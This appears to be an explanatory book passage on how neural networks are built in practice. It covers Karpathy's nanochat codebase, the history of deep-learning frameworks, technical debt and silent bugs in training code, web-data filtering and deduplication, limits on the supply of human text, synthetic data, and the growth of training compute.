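The larger model comes from *nanochat*, which Karpathy released in October 2025. It covers every stage of building a small chatbot, from preparing the text to serving a web page where users can talk to it. At release it had 8,304 lines in 44 files and relied on PyTorch for arrays, gradients and kernels. A separate file of 2,004 lines listed the exact versions of the outside packages it needed. Nearly all of the code is Python, with a little Rust for training the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens (Willison, 2025). The basic run took 3 hours and 51 minutes on eight rented GPUs, which together cost about $24 an hour. By spring 2026, a later version could train a model that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for about $48.

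Few of the 8,304 lines concern the training loop. The files listed in the *nanochat* documentation load text in shards, save and restore the model, run benchmark tests, fine-tune the model on conversations, and generate replies efficiently by storing intermediate results for the words so far.

Another part of the code handles precision. Training runs faster and takes less memory with 16-bit numbers, but they are less precise. In the bfloat16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a weight stored in that format equals 1 and training adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, so a thousand such updates would leave the weight at 1 instead of 2. Nanochat therefore stores most weights as 32-bit numbers and converts them to bfloat16 only for the forward calculation.

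Nanochat runs on one machine with up to eight GPUs. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and make the same update to the weights. This works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. On a single GPU, the program processes the parts one after another and adds up their gradients before it updates the weights. This relies on the same accumulation that causes errors when a `zero_grad()` call is missing. The results are nearly identical, but the run takes eight times as long as on eight GPUs.

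This arrangement fails when the model no longer fits on one GPU. With Adam and 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs 4 bytes for itself, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs 1,120 gigabytes, the full memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, before counting any intermediate results. Libraries such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed can split a single large multiplication among several GPUs, which then have to exchange partial results at every layer. They can also put different layers on different GPUs and pass the data from one to the next. Much of their code controls which GPU holds which numbers and when the GPUs exchange them.

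The larger the run, the more often some component breaks. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.8 hours in training runs on 16,000 GPUs. The software has to regularly save a checkpoint containing the weights, the optimiser's averages and the position in the dataset, so that after a failure it can restart from the last checkpoint on working machines. With hourly checkpoints, a failure wastes half an hour of computation on average, plus the restart time.

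PyTorch is much larger than nanochat, with well over a million lines, mostly Python and C++. It needs kernels for each operation on several kinds of chip and in several number formats, and most operations also have a matching rule for the backward pass. A sixteen-line script depends on a small fraction of this code.

### Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX

Krizhevsky had to write GPU code for AlexNet because existing tools automated too little of the work. One of them was Theano, which researchers at the Université de Montréal had developed since the late 2000s. Users wrote a formula symbolically, and Theano derived the gradients and compiled the calculation for a CPU or GPU. Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, followed in 2013. Its users described a network as a list of layers in a text file, so standard image networks required almost no programming. Adding a new kind of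 layer, however, usually meant writing its forward and backward steps in C++.

In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, which also built a complete graph of the calculation before running it and could spread the work over many chips and machines. Chollet released Keras the same year. It let users define and train networks in short, readable code, at first on top of Theano and then on TensorFlow as well.

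Theano and early TensorFlow required the programmer to build the graph before running it, which made mistakes hard to trace because the error appeared far from the line that caused it. PyTorch, like the Japanese library Chainer before it, records the graph while ordinary Python code runs, as microgpt does. A programmer can print an intermediate value or use a normal loop for sentences of different lengths. But the library runs one operation at a time, so it has less opportunity to optimise the whole calculation. The two designs later converged. TensorFlow made immediate execution its default in 2019, and PyTorch added an optional compiler in 2023.

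Google's JAX, released in 2018, transforms Python functions. Given a function that computes L from a and b, `jax.grad` returns a new function that computes the gradient with respect to a. For Karpathy's example, `jax.grad(L)(2.0, 3.0)` gives 4. Other commands compile a function or apply it to a batch, and programmers can combine them. Google has trained its Gemini models with JAX.

Theano's developers ended major work on it in 2017, and Caffe's successor became part of PyTorch in 2018. Keras survives as a layer that can run on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,928 open-source Python projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. PyTorch appeared in 78% of them and TensorFlow in 38%, and over half used more than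 one machine learning library. Before this filtering, about 255,000 GitHub projects depended on PyTorch and 234,000 on TensorFlow, so PyTorch's lead seems to come mainly from larger and more popular projects. The study selected projects that used PyTorch, TensorFlow or scikit-learn, a library of older learning methods, so it cannot show how common JAX is.

### What the script leaves out

The sixteen-line script never saves the weights, so the trained network is lost when the program ends. The script also has no test set. Someone who wanted to use the network to read postcodes would have to add both, along with a good deal more.

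The `data` line works because other people had already collected, labelled, centred and scaled the images. New scans would need a data pipeline, a series of programs that fetch the images, reject unreadable ones and convert the rest to the same format. The finished network also needs a serving program, which receives images, prepares them exactly as the training images were prepared, and returns the network's answers. If the serving program swapped the values for ink and paper, for example, the network would get most digits wrong without producing an error message. Someone also has to monitor the system after launch, because new images will differ from the training images as pens, scanners and customers change.

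*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the burden of this surrounding work. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term that compares a shortcut in code to a loan that costs more the longer it goes unpaid. The paper argues that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software and some of their own. It estimates that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. The paper gives no measurements for this figure, so it is best taken as an informed guess.

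Their more lasting argument is about dependence on data. In ordinary software, a programmer can often change one component without affecting others, provided its inputs and outputs keep the same meaning. A trained model uses all its inputs together, so a change to one can alter the weight it should give to the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If another team fixes a faulty measurement that a model was trained on, the model's predictions may even get worse, because its weights compensate for the fault.

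"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a shop that replaces its product numbers but keeps both the old and new ones in the system for a while. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. Every program still runs, but the predictions for those products get worse. A compiler can list the places where a piece of code is used, but few tools do the same for a column of data.

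Parts of this account can be checked against two later studies of actual code. Sens and colleagues found that on average 42% of the files and 34% of the functions in their projects had to do with machine learning. The shares fell to 31% and 24% in projects that applied machine learning to a practical problem. Ordinary code makes up the majority, as the Google engineers said, though by a much smaller margin than 95 to 5. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the study counted any function that uses a machine learning library, including some that Sculley and colleagues would probably call glue, and because public projects contain less of the internal supporting code of a company like Google. Only a third of the projects had any unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions), and in those the tests directly covered a median of 6% of the functions.

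Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, used a trained classifier to find code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". They compared 159 projects built around large language models (LLMs), 159 older machine learning projects and 159 ordinary ones. The share of comments admitting a shortcut was 3.95% for the LLM projects, 4.10% for the older machine learning projects and 3.23% for the ordinary ones. The rate for the older machine learning projects was 1.27 times the ordinary rate, whereas an earlier study by other researchers, using data from 2015 to 2021, found that machine learning projects had twice the ordinary rate.

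The gap may have narrowed because frameworks now do more of the work, as the researchers suggest, but the projects have also aged and the samples differ. The measure is also rough, since 44% of the 377 flagged comments that the researchers read from language model projects were not admissions of debt. They did not report the same check for the other two groups, and a different error rate there could widen or remove a gap of less than one percentage point. The study does support the older claim about where the debt is found. Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30% of the admissions in the language model projects and pretraining for 23%, compared with 8% for evaluation. About a fifth of the debt that the researchers could classify was of kinds they had not seen in earlier work, and half of that was temporary code needed until someone else's library was updated.

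### Bugs that lower accuracy without an error

A mistake in ordinary code often crashes the program or gives a visibly wrong answer. Training code can contain a mistake and still produce a working model, because the optimiser adjusts the weights to suit whatever calculation the code performs.

Suppose someone adds `nn.Softmax(dim=1)` to the end of the `model` line in the digit script so that the classifier outputs probabilities. `CrossEntropyLoss` already includes softmax, so the program now applies it twice. The array shapes still match, and PyTorch raises no error. The loss starts at about 2.30, as it should, and then falls.

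The first softmax puts every output between 0 and 1, so the best possible output is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. The second softmax turns that output into a probability of e / (e + 9) = 0.232 for the right digit, so the loss cannot drop below −ln 0.232, or about 1.46, even if the network is perfect.

The extra softmax does more harm to the gradients. Suppose the network gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.001. In the correct script, the gradient for the right digit's score is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, which pushes that score up strongly. With the extra softmax it is about −0.001, nearly 900 times weaker, so the network hardly learns from its most confident mistakes. It still learns from other mistakes, and softmax does not change which digit has the highest score. The programmer would probably see reasonable accuracy, though lower than the correct script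 would reach, and might blame the size of the network or the quality of the data.

A simple test for this is to train repeatedly on a single batch. The correct script can memorise ten images and bring the loss close to 0, whereas the faulty one stays above 1.46. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages this test with 17 others in a library that checks a PyTorch model in about a second. Another of its tests replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks whether the outputs for the remaining examples change. They should not, but they did for GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm collection, so its output for one photograph depended on the others in the batch.

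Gwardys also inserted artificial bugs into 191 models of types not used in developing the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 40% for an older set of checks. But it could detect only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from a programmers' help site, because most of the 28 showed up outside the model or only during training. The 78% rate is therefore a poor guide to how many real bugs such checks would catch.

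Large training runs have more places for these faults. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The loss curve looked normal, but copies of the weights on different GPUs, which should have stayed identical, diverged and made the saved checkpoints invalid. The engineers took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that observes correct runs, derives rules from them (for example, that certain copies must match) and checks new runs against those rules. It caught 18 of 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced, each within one training step of when it occurred.

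Amazon's engineers compare each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, explain that for a single training step they compute the gradients twice, once with the training software (g) and once with a slow, precise version of the model (g_ref), and measure the relative difference:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If g_ref is (3, 4) and g is (3.3, 4.4), then s = 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Rounding and randomness also cause small differences, so the engineers measure both effects first and flag a problem only when s exceeds four times the larger one. They use simpler checks for other parts of the run. Before loading a model, they fill all its parameters with an invalid value, so any that the loading code skips are easy to see.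 To test saving, they train for one step with a learning rate of 0 and check that the saved weights exactly equal the originals.

In September and October 2026, they found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, on five recent language models and three training frameworks. That count is high, but few people had yet trained these new models with this software, and older combinations would probably have fewer problems. Established libraries have silent bugs too. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that found all 11 known silent bugs its developers had reproduced from Megatron-LM and another Nvidia library. It then found three new ones in the latest versions, and Nvidia confirmed them.

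Faults can also begin after training, in the software that runs finished language models for users. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 reports of silent errors in this software. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of the cases, was text that read normally but scored lower on standard tests. A developer who sees such a drop may retrain a model that works correctly.

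## Data: how the training set determines what a model can do

Even when the training code has no faults, a network learns only what lowers its loss on its training examples. Adding open-topped 8s to the training set can therefore stop the digit network from misreading them. Suppose only 50 of its 50,000 training images show an open-topped 8. The loss is an average over all the images, so those 50 have little influence on it. If a developer adds 950 more, open-topped 8s go from 0.1% of the images to about 2%, and reading them correctly lowers the loss nearly twenty times as much.

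In April 2019, Karpathy told Tesla's investors about a network for marking objects in camera images that kept marking a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate object. His team collected pictures of similar scenes from customers' cars, labelled each car and its bicycle as one object, and retrained the network without writing a rule about bicycle racks.

Some AI researchers regard a trained model as little more than an approximation of its data. Will DePue endorses this view in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), and suggests that leading language models have seemed so alike because they learned from much the same internet. This is a fair rule of thumb for models trained on vast amounts of text, but it doesn't always hold. D'Amour and colleagues trained many models on the same data and found that they behaved differently in stress tests.

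### Shortcuts and wrong labels

A model can also learn something other than the intended task from its training examples. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against about 1% of the NIH images, so a network could lower its loss by identifying the hospital an image came from. The networks could do this for more than 99.9% of images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in a corner of the X-ray.

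Accuracy here is the chance that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so guessing gets 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals only by which hospital they came from gives 0.861.

A developer can remove this shortcut by selecting images so that both hospitals have the same proportion of pneumonia cases. Other clues remain, such as the type of scanner staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds, and someone has to think of each one before it can be removed.

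Labels can also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained models to flag doubtful labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, then asked people to check the flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, about 6% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. These are minimum figures, because people generally checked only the flagged labels.

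Scattered errors in training data do less harm than one might expect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 near-identical pictures of huskies, 940 have the label "husky" and 60 have the label "malamute" by accident. If the network gives "husky" a probability of p and "malamute" the rest, its average loss is

−0.94 ln p − 0.06 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.94, so the network still answers "husky", with a little less confidence. Systematic errors are worse. If the labellers call every dark husky a malamute, the network will learn to do the same. A large network can also memorise individual mistakes. Northcutt and his colleagues found that larger networks tended to reproduce label errors more than smaller ones did, so a test set with wrong labels can favour the worse model.

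### How researchers built ImageNet

ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet, shows how much human work a labelled dataset takes. *ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton University built it.

1. Choose the categories. The group took them from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms together and arranges the groups from general to specific, such as "dog", "working dog" and "husky". It aimed for 500 to 1,000 pictures in each.
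2. Search for candidates. A program sent the synonyms to several image search engines, and sent translations in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian as well. Only about 10% of the results showed the right thing, so the group gathered more than 10,000 candidates per category on average.
3. Pay people to check them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a definition and marked the pictures that contained the object.
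4. Combine their votes. Several people judged each picture. For each category, at least ten workers first judged a sample, and the level of disagreement determined how many votes later pictures needed. "Burmese cat" needed more than "cat".

By 2009 the group had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, about 610 per category, so it had discarded roughly 94% of the candidates. The collection later grew to about 14 million pictures.

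An independent check of 80 categories found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct, whereas Northcutt's team found a 6% error rate. The two checks used different questions. The workers who built ImageNet answered yes or no to a single category, so a photograph of a desk with a computer on it could pass as "desk". Northcutt's reviewers saw the existing label beside an alternative suggested by a model, and could choose either, both or neither.

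### How a web crawl becomes training text

Language models do not need labellers in pretraining, because they learn to predict the next token and the text already contains it. Developers work instead on choosing the text. Most start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens.

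*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much data is lost at each stage of making such a corpus.

| Step | Documents left | Removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | – |
| Apply rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | 23% |
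| Cut repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |
| Select by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | about 67% |

About one document in eighty survives the filters. The rest are not necessarily of poor quality, because the first filters remove everything that is not in English. These filters also remove spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages that are mostly symbols or repeated text.

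To find exact duplicates, a program computes a short code from each text, called a hash, and compares the codes. Near-duplicates, such as one press release on two sites with different headers, need a looser test called MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe their settings for it. The program lists every five-word sequence in a document, gives each a fixed, random-looking number, and keeps the lowest. Two documents have the same lowest number with probability s, the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. The program repeats this with 112 different numberings, sorted into 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

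1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75, and more than 99.9% for s = 0.9. The test therefore flags most pairs that are at least three-quarters alike and does not flag most others.

Removing more data does not always give better models. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, which left 4 trillion of 36 trillion tokens, but test models trained on the result hardly improved. In a 2013 crawl, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online and appear in many crawls, so the procedure had removed them from the older ones. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. The Olmo team removed duplicates across all crawls, but then repeated some of the best documents.

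The Olmo team trained a small classifier to score the quality of web pages. Its positive examples were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions, and its negative examples were ordinary web text, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful answer. The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels.

To choose the proportions of each kind of text, the team trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of sources and topics, and fitted formulas that predicted test performance from the mixture. The mixture with the best predicted performance had much more science and software text than the web does. Web pages made up 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7% and Wikipedia 0.04%. The team had only 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so it repeated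 them about four and a half times on average during training.

Every threshold in such a pipeline trades quantity for quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent pipeline that began with 97 billion documents, after exact duplicates had been removed. Its developers applied quality classifiers to general English and science pages, but not to mathematics pages.

### Experiments that change only the data

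To measure the effect of the data alone, researchers train the same network for the same number of steps on different datasets. Penedo and colleagues did this to test their choices at each stage of building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on each dataset to average out chance differences. In total they used more than 70 models and about 80,000 GPU hours. To make a subset called FineWeb-Edu, they had a large language model grade sample pages for educational value and trained a small classifier to imitate the grades. Models trained on the 1.3 trillion tokens that passed did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the full corpus.

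Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens from various sources. The scores below are averages over twelve tests, out of 100, and are low because the models are small.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages rated low for educational value | 8.83 |
| FineWeb pages rated high | 11.82 |
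| DataComp-LM, another filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| Half highly rated pages, half web text rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |

Repeat runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, so these gaps are real. They are also large compared with the effect of model size. Training a model five times as large on the last of these mixtures, which took about five times the compute, raised the score from 15.31 to 16.85. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of data relative to model size, because 21 billion tokens are too few to show the larger model's full advantage.

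### When the data resembles the test

Part of the gain in that experiment may come from the format of the rewritten text, which included worked problems and questions with answers, since many of the tests also consist of questions. For example, tables followed by a question raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DataComp-LM. That result alone adds about 1.6 points to the average over twelve tests, nearly half of the 3.4 points by which the best set of rewrites, also tables, beat DataComp-LM overall.

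The same tables lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description of an everyday scene, from 9.25 to 7.66. The tables would therefore look like excellent data or harmful data depending on whether they were judged only by SQuAD or only by HellaSwag. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general data quality with "benchmark-format alignment".

A team can also bias a corpus toward a benchmark while building it. Penedo and colleagues chose some of FineWeb's filters partly by how much they improved HellaSwag scores, because HellaSwag gave clear signals in small experiments. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Hans Gundlach, 2026) estimates how much FineWeb-Edu reduced the training data Karpathy needed to reproduce GPT-2. He matched the largest version's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens, three to four times fewer than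 the original's roughly 100 billion. But Gundlach points out that FineWeb-Edu may just be unusually similar to HellaSwag, and some of GPT-2's training was wasted on repeated passes through a smaller dataset.

One safeguard is to keep some tests from a model's developers until release, as the Olmo team did with four. On one of these, a programming test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.8, while its predecessor, which had nearly the same architecture, scored 8.2. Its gains in programming were therefore not confined to the tests the team had tuned for. This is only a partial check, because the team picked the held-out tests to match abilities it was already targeting.

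### From a million words to trillions

Before deep learning took over, researchers already had evidence that more data helps. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". Any correctly written text can serve as training data for this task. Researchers at the time typically used a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and all four learning methods they tried were still improving at that size. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its effort between inventing algorithms and collecting text.

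In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued more generally that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained vision networks on 300 million images from Google. About 20% of the labels were wrong, yet performance on standard vision tasks kept rising with the logarithm of the number of images, so going from 30 million to 300 million helped about as much as going from 3 million to 30 million. Only large networks got the full benefit.

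More data still helps, at a falling rate. For a model of fixed size, researchers usually describe the loss on new text as E + B / D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and E, B and β are fitted constants. With β at 0.3, which is a typical value, ten times as much text halves the part of the loss that more text can remove. (How to divide a budget between text and model size is a matter for the next section.)

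Since 2009, developers have stopped believing that volume makes up for poor quality. They now discard most of the data they collect, but stricter filtering leaves less to train on. Meta trained Llama 3, its main model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A training run of that length on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu alone would have to go through it more than eleven times.

### The supply of human-written text

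The main estimate of how much text exists still comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), by the research group Epoch AI. The paper estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continue, developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Training sets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and at that rate Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 300 trillion in a little over three years, which is within that period.

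The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. According to Epoch AI, it then raised its estimate of the stock about fivefold, because other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can be as useful as books and papers. It raised the estimate by a further two to five times because models can be trained on the same text more than once. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens. That matches the older estimate and seems to use the stricter definition, so it conflicts with the newer estimate less than it appears to.

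New writing will not close the gap. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, or 12% to 20% of its present size a year, and many of those are new copies of old pages. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much text their latest models use, so it is hard to say whether they have reached the limit. Several research teams wrote in 2026 as if they had. The limit came earlier in fields such as mathematics and in languages with little text online.

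Developers can still improve models somewhat without more text. They can enlarge the model while keeping the dataset the same, which Epoch AI expects to bring gains for a while before they level off. They can also train on images and video, though a frame of video holds much less useful information than a paragraph. Researchers have most closely studied two other options, training on the same text repeatedly and training on text written by models.

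### Repeated passes over the same text

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost the same benefit as training on new text. Beyond that, each pass adds less, and eventually the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. In an extreme case in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model with about a fortieth of the recommended amount of text for its size was at its best after 16 of 100 passes, and its loss on new text rose over the remaining 84.

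Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to find out when this happens. Their simplest formula is

loss = (loss expected if all the text were new) + P × R × N / U

Here R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens and P is a fitted constant. Larger models and smaller datasets increase the penalty. More detailed versions of the formula fit better, and in them each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

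For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the standard rule, which treats repeated text as new, recommends a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues' formula recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both, the smaller model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20.4 options, compared with 17.7 for the larger one. They also found that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, cut the penalty by about 70%.

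Repeating only part of a dataset can also harm a model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave 10% of each training run to repeated documents and varied how many there were and how often each appeared. A large set repeated a few times did little harm because it was nearly as good as new text. A tiny set repeated thousands of times was also less harmful, probably because the model can memorise it easily. The most harmful repetition lay between these extremes. For a model with 344 million parameters, it was about 4.5 million tokens, each seen about 155 times, and the run ended no better than one with a third less compute and no repeats. All the models were small, and the most damaging number of repeats fell as model size increased, so developers of large models have reason to look for documents that recur only a few dozen times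 or fewer.

### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. The safest kind comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and discard the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues regard this as an established method. Most text can't be checked this way, and the evidence for using synthetic data there is more mixed.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, model-written text and mixtures of the two. The model-written text included rephrased web pages and new "textbooks" generated from keywords. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the dataset was large. Textbooks alone gave clearly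 worse results.

The speed-up probably overstates what a careful developer would gain, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered and rewriting also made up for some of the missing filtering. Niklaus and colleagues still found gains when they compared their rewrites with filtered text. Replacing half of the highly rated pages with rewritten low-rated ones raised the average score from 11.82 to 12.99, so rewriting can recover useful text from pages that a filter would discard.

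Rewriting text with a model is also cheap. A model with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. The finished dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 GPU hours to produce, which would cost about $44,000 at the hourly GPU price Karpathy paid to train nanochat.

Kang and colleagues settled on about 30% synthetic text, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kang's study measured the loss on text written by people, while Niklaus's measured test scores, which benefit from training text in question-and-answer formats. Both studies found that synthetic text works better mixed with web text than alone.

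Training data written by a model can be too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to turn web pages into maths problems and looked at 10,000 outputs from each. Of those from Alibaba's Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the instructions less well, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its outputs contained a complete solution. But its text was much more varied, and models trained on it scored higher than those trained on Qwen 3's.

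Researchers worry most about training models on the output of earlier models over many generations. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeated this cycle with a small language model, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare facts show the cause most clearly. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each generation learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, later generations can't learn about it, because they train only on the output of models that never saw it.

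That experiment replaced all the human text at each step, which a sensible developer would not do. Kang and colleagues tested a single generation and found no decline with rephrased pages, though mixtures with textbooks showed the pattern that theories of collapse predict. Rephrasing is probably safer because each output starts from something a person wrote. Neither study shows what will happen as the web fills with model-written pages that a crawler cannot distinguish from human-written ones.

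### Paying for new data

Rewriting changes the form of knowledge but adds little that was not already in the source or the rewriting model. DePue argues that much of what people know at work has never been online, so labs have to buy it. They license archives, scan books, and pay specialists such as doctors and programmers to write examples or set tasks that a program can grade. He estimates that labs already spend about $7 billion a year with outside suppliers, and expects more than $100 billion by 2030. These are one writer's figures, and the second depends on his view that models will keep needing as much data as they do now.

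Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and suspects that better data explains most of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given ability. But companies may not be willing to sell their data. A reader of DePue's essay pointed out that a company's internal records are part of its advantage over competitors, and that training a model on them would give that advantage to the model's other customers.

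## Compute: why larger training runs give better models

A network can learn from extra text only if it has enough weights, and more weights mean more arithmetic for every token. Developers have increased compute, the total arithmetic in a training run, faster than any other input. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

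For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate. When a network processes a token, it uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much again, so training costs about 6 FLOP per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate for models at OpenAI. The estimate gives about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Karpathy's nanochat model, which has 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 38 billion tokens. That run took 33 hours on eight GPUs, so each GPU did about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

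### Why neural networks can use so many chips

Most of this arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, which many processors can share. For a batch of ten images, the first layer of the digit network produces 300 totals. No total depends on any other, so 300 processors could each work out one at the same time. Few ordinary programs divide up so well. A payroll program, for example, has to work out each employee's gross pay before the tax, and the tax before the net pay. If a program spends 5% of its running time on steps that must run one after another, adding processors can't make it more than 20 times faster.

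Suitable chips were already on sale. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most were for video games, which, like training, need huge numbers of simple calculations. At nanochat's speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one GPU about 70 years, but a thousand GPUs would finish it in 25 days if they lost no time exchanging numbers.

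Training updates have to run in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one left. Developers therefore use extra chips to train a larger network or to process a larger batch in each update. The exponents fitted by Kaplan and colleagues imply that a developer with ten times the compute should train a network 5.4 times as large, with batches 1.7 times as large but only 7% more updates. Later researchers moved much of the increase from network size to the amount of training data, for reasons given below.

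### How fast training compute has grown

Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual estimate. The largest training run whose size is publicly known is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. Over just under 13 years, that is an average increase of about fivefold a year.

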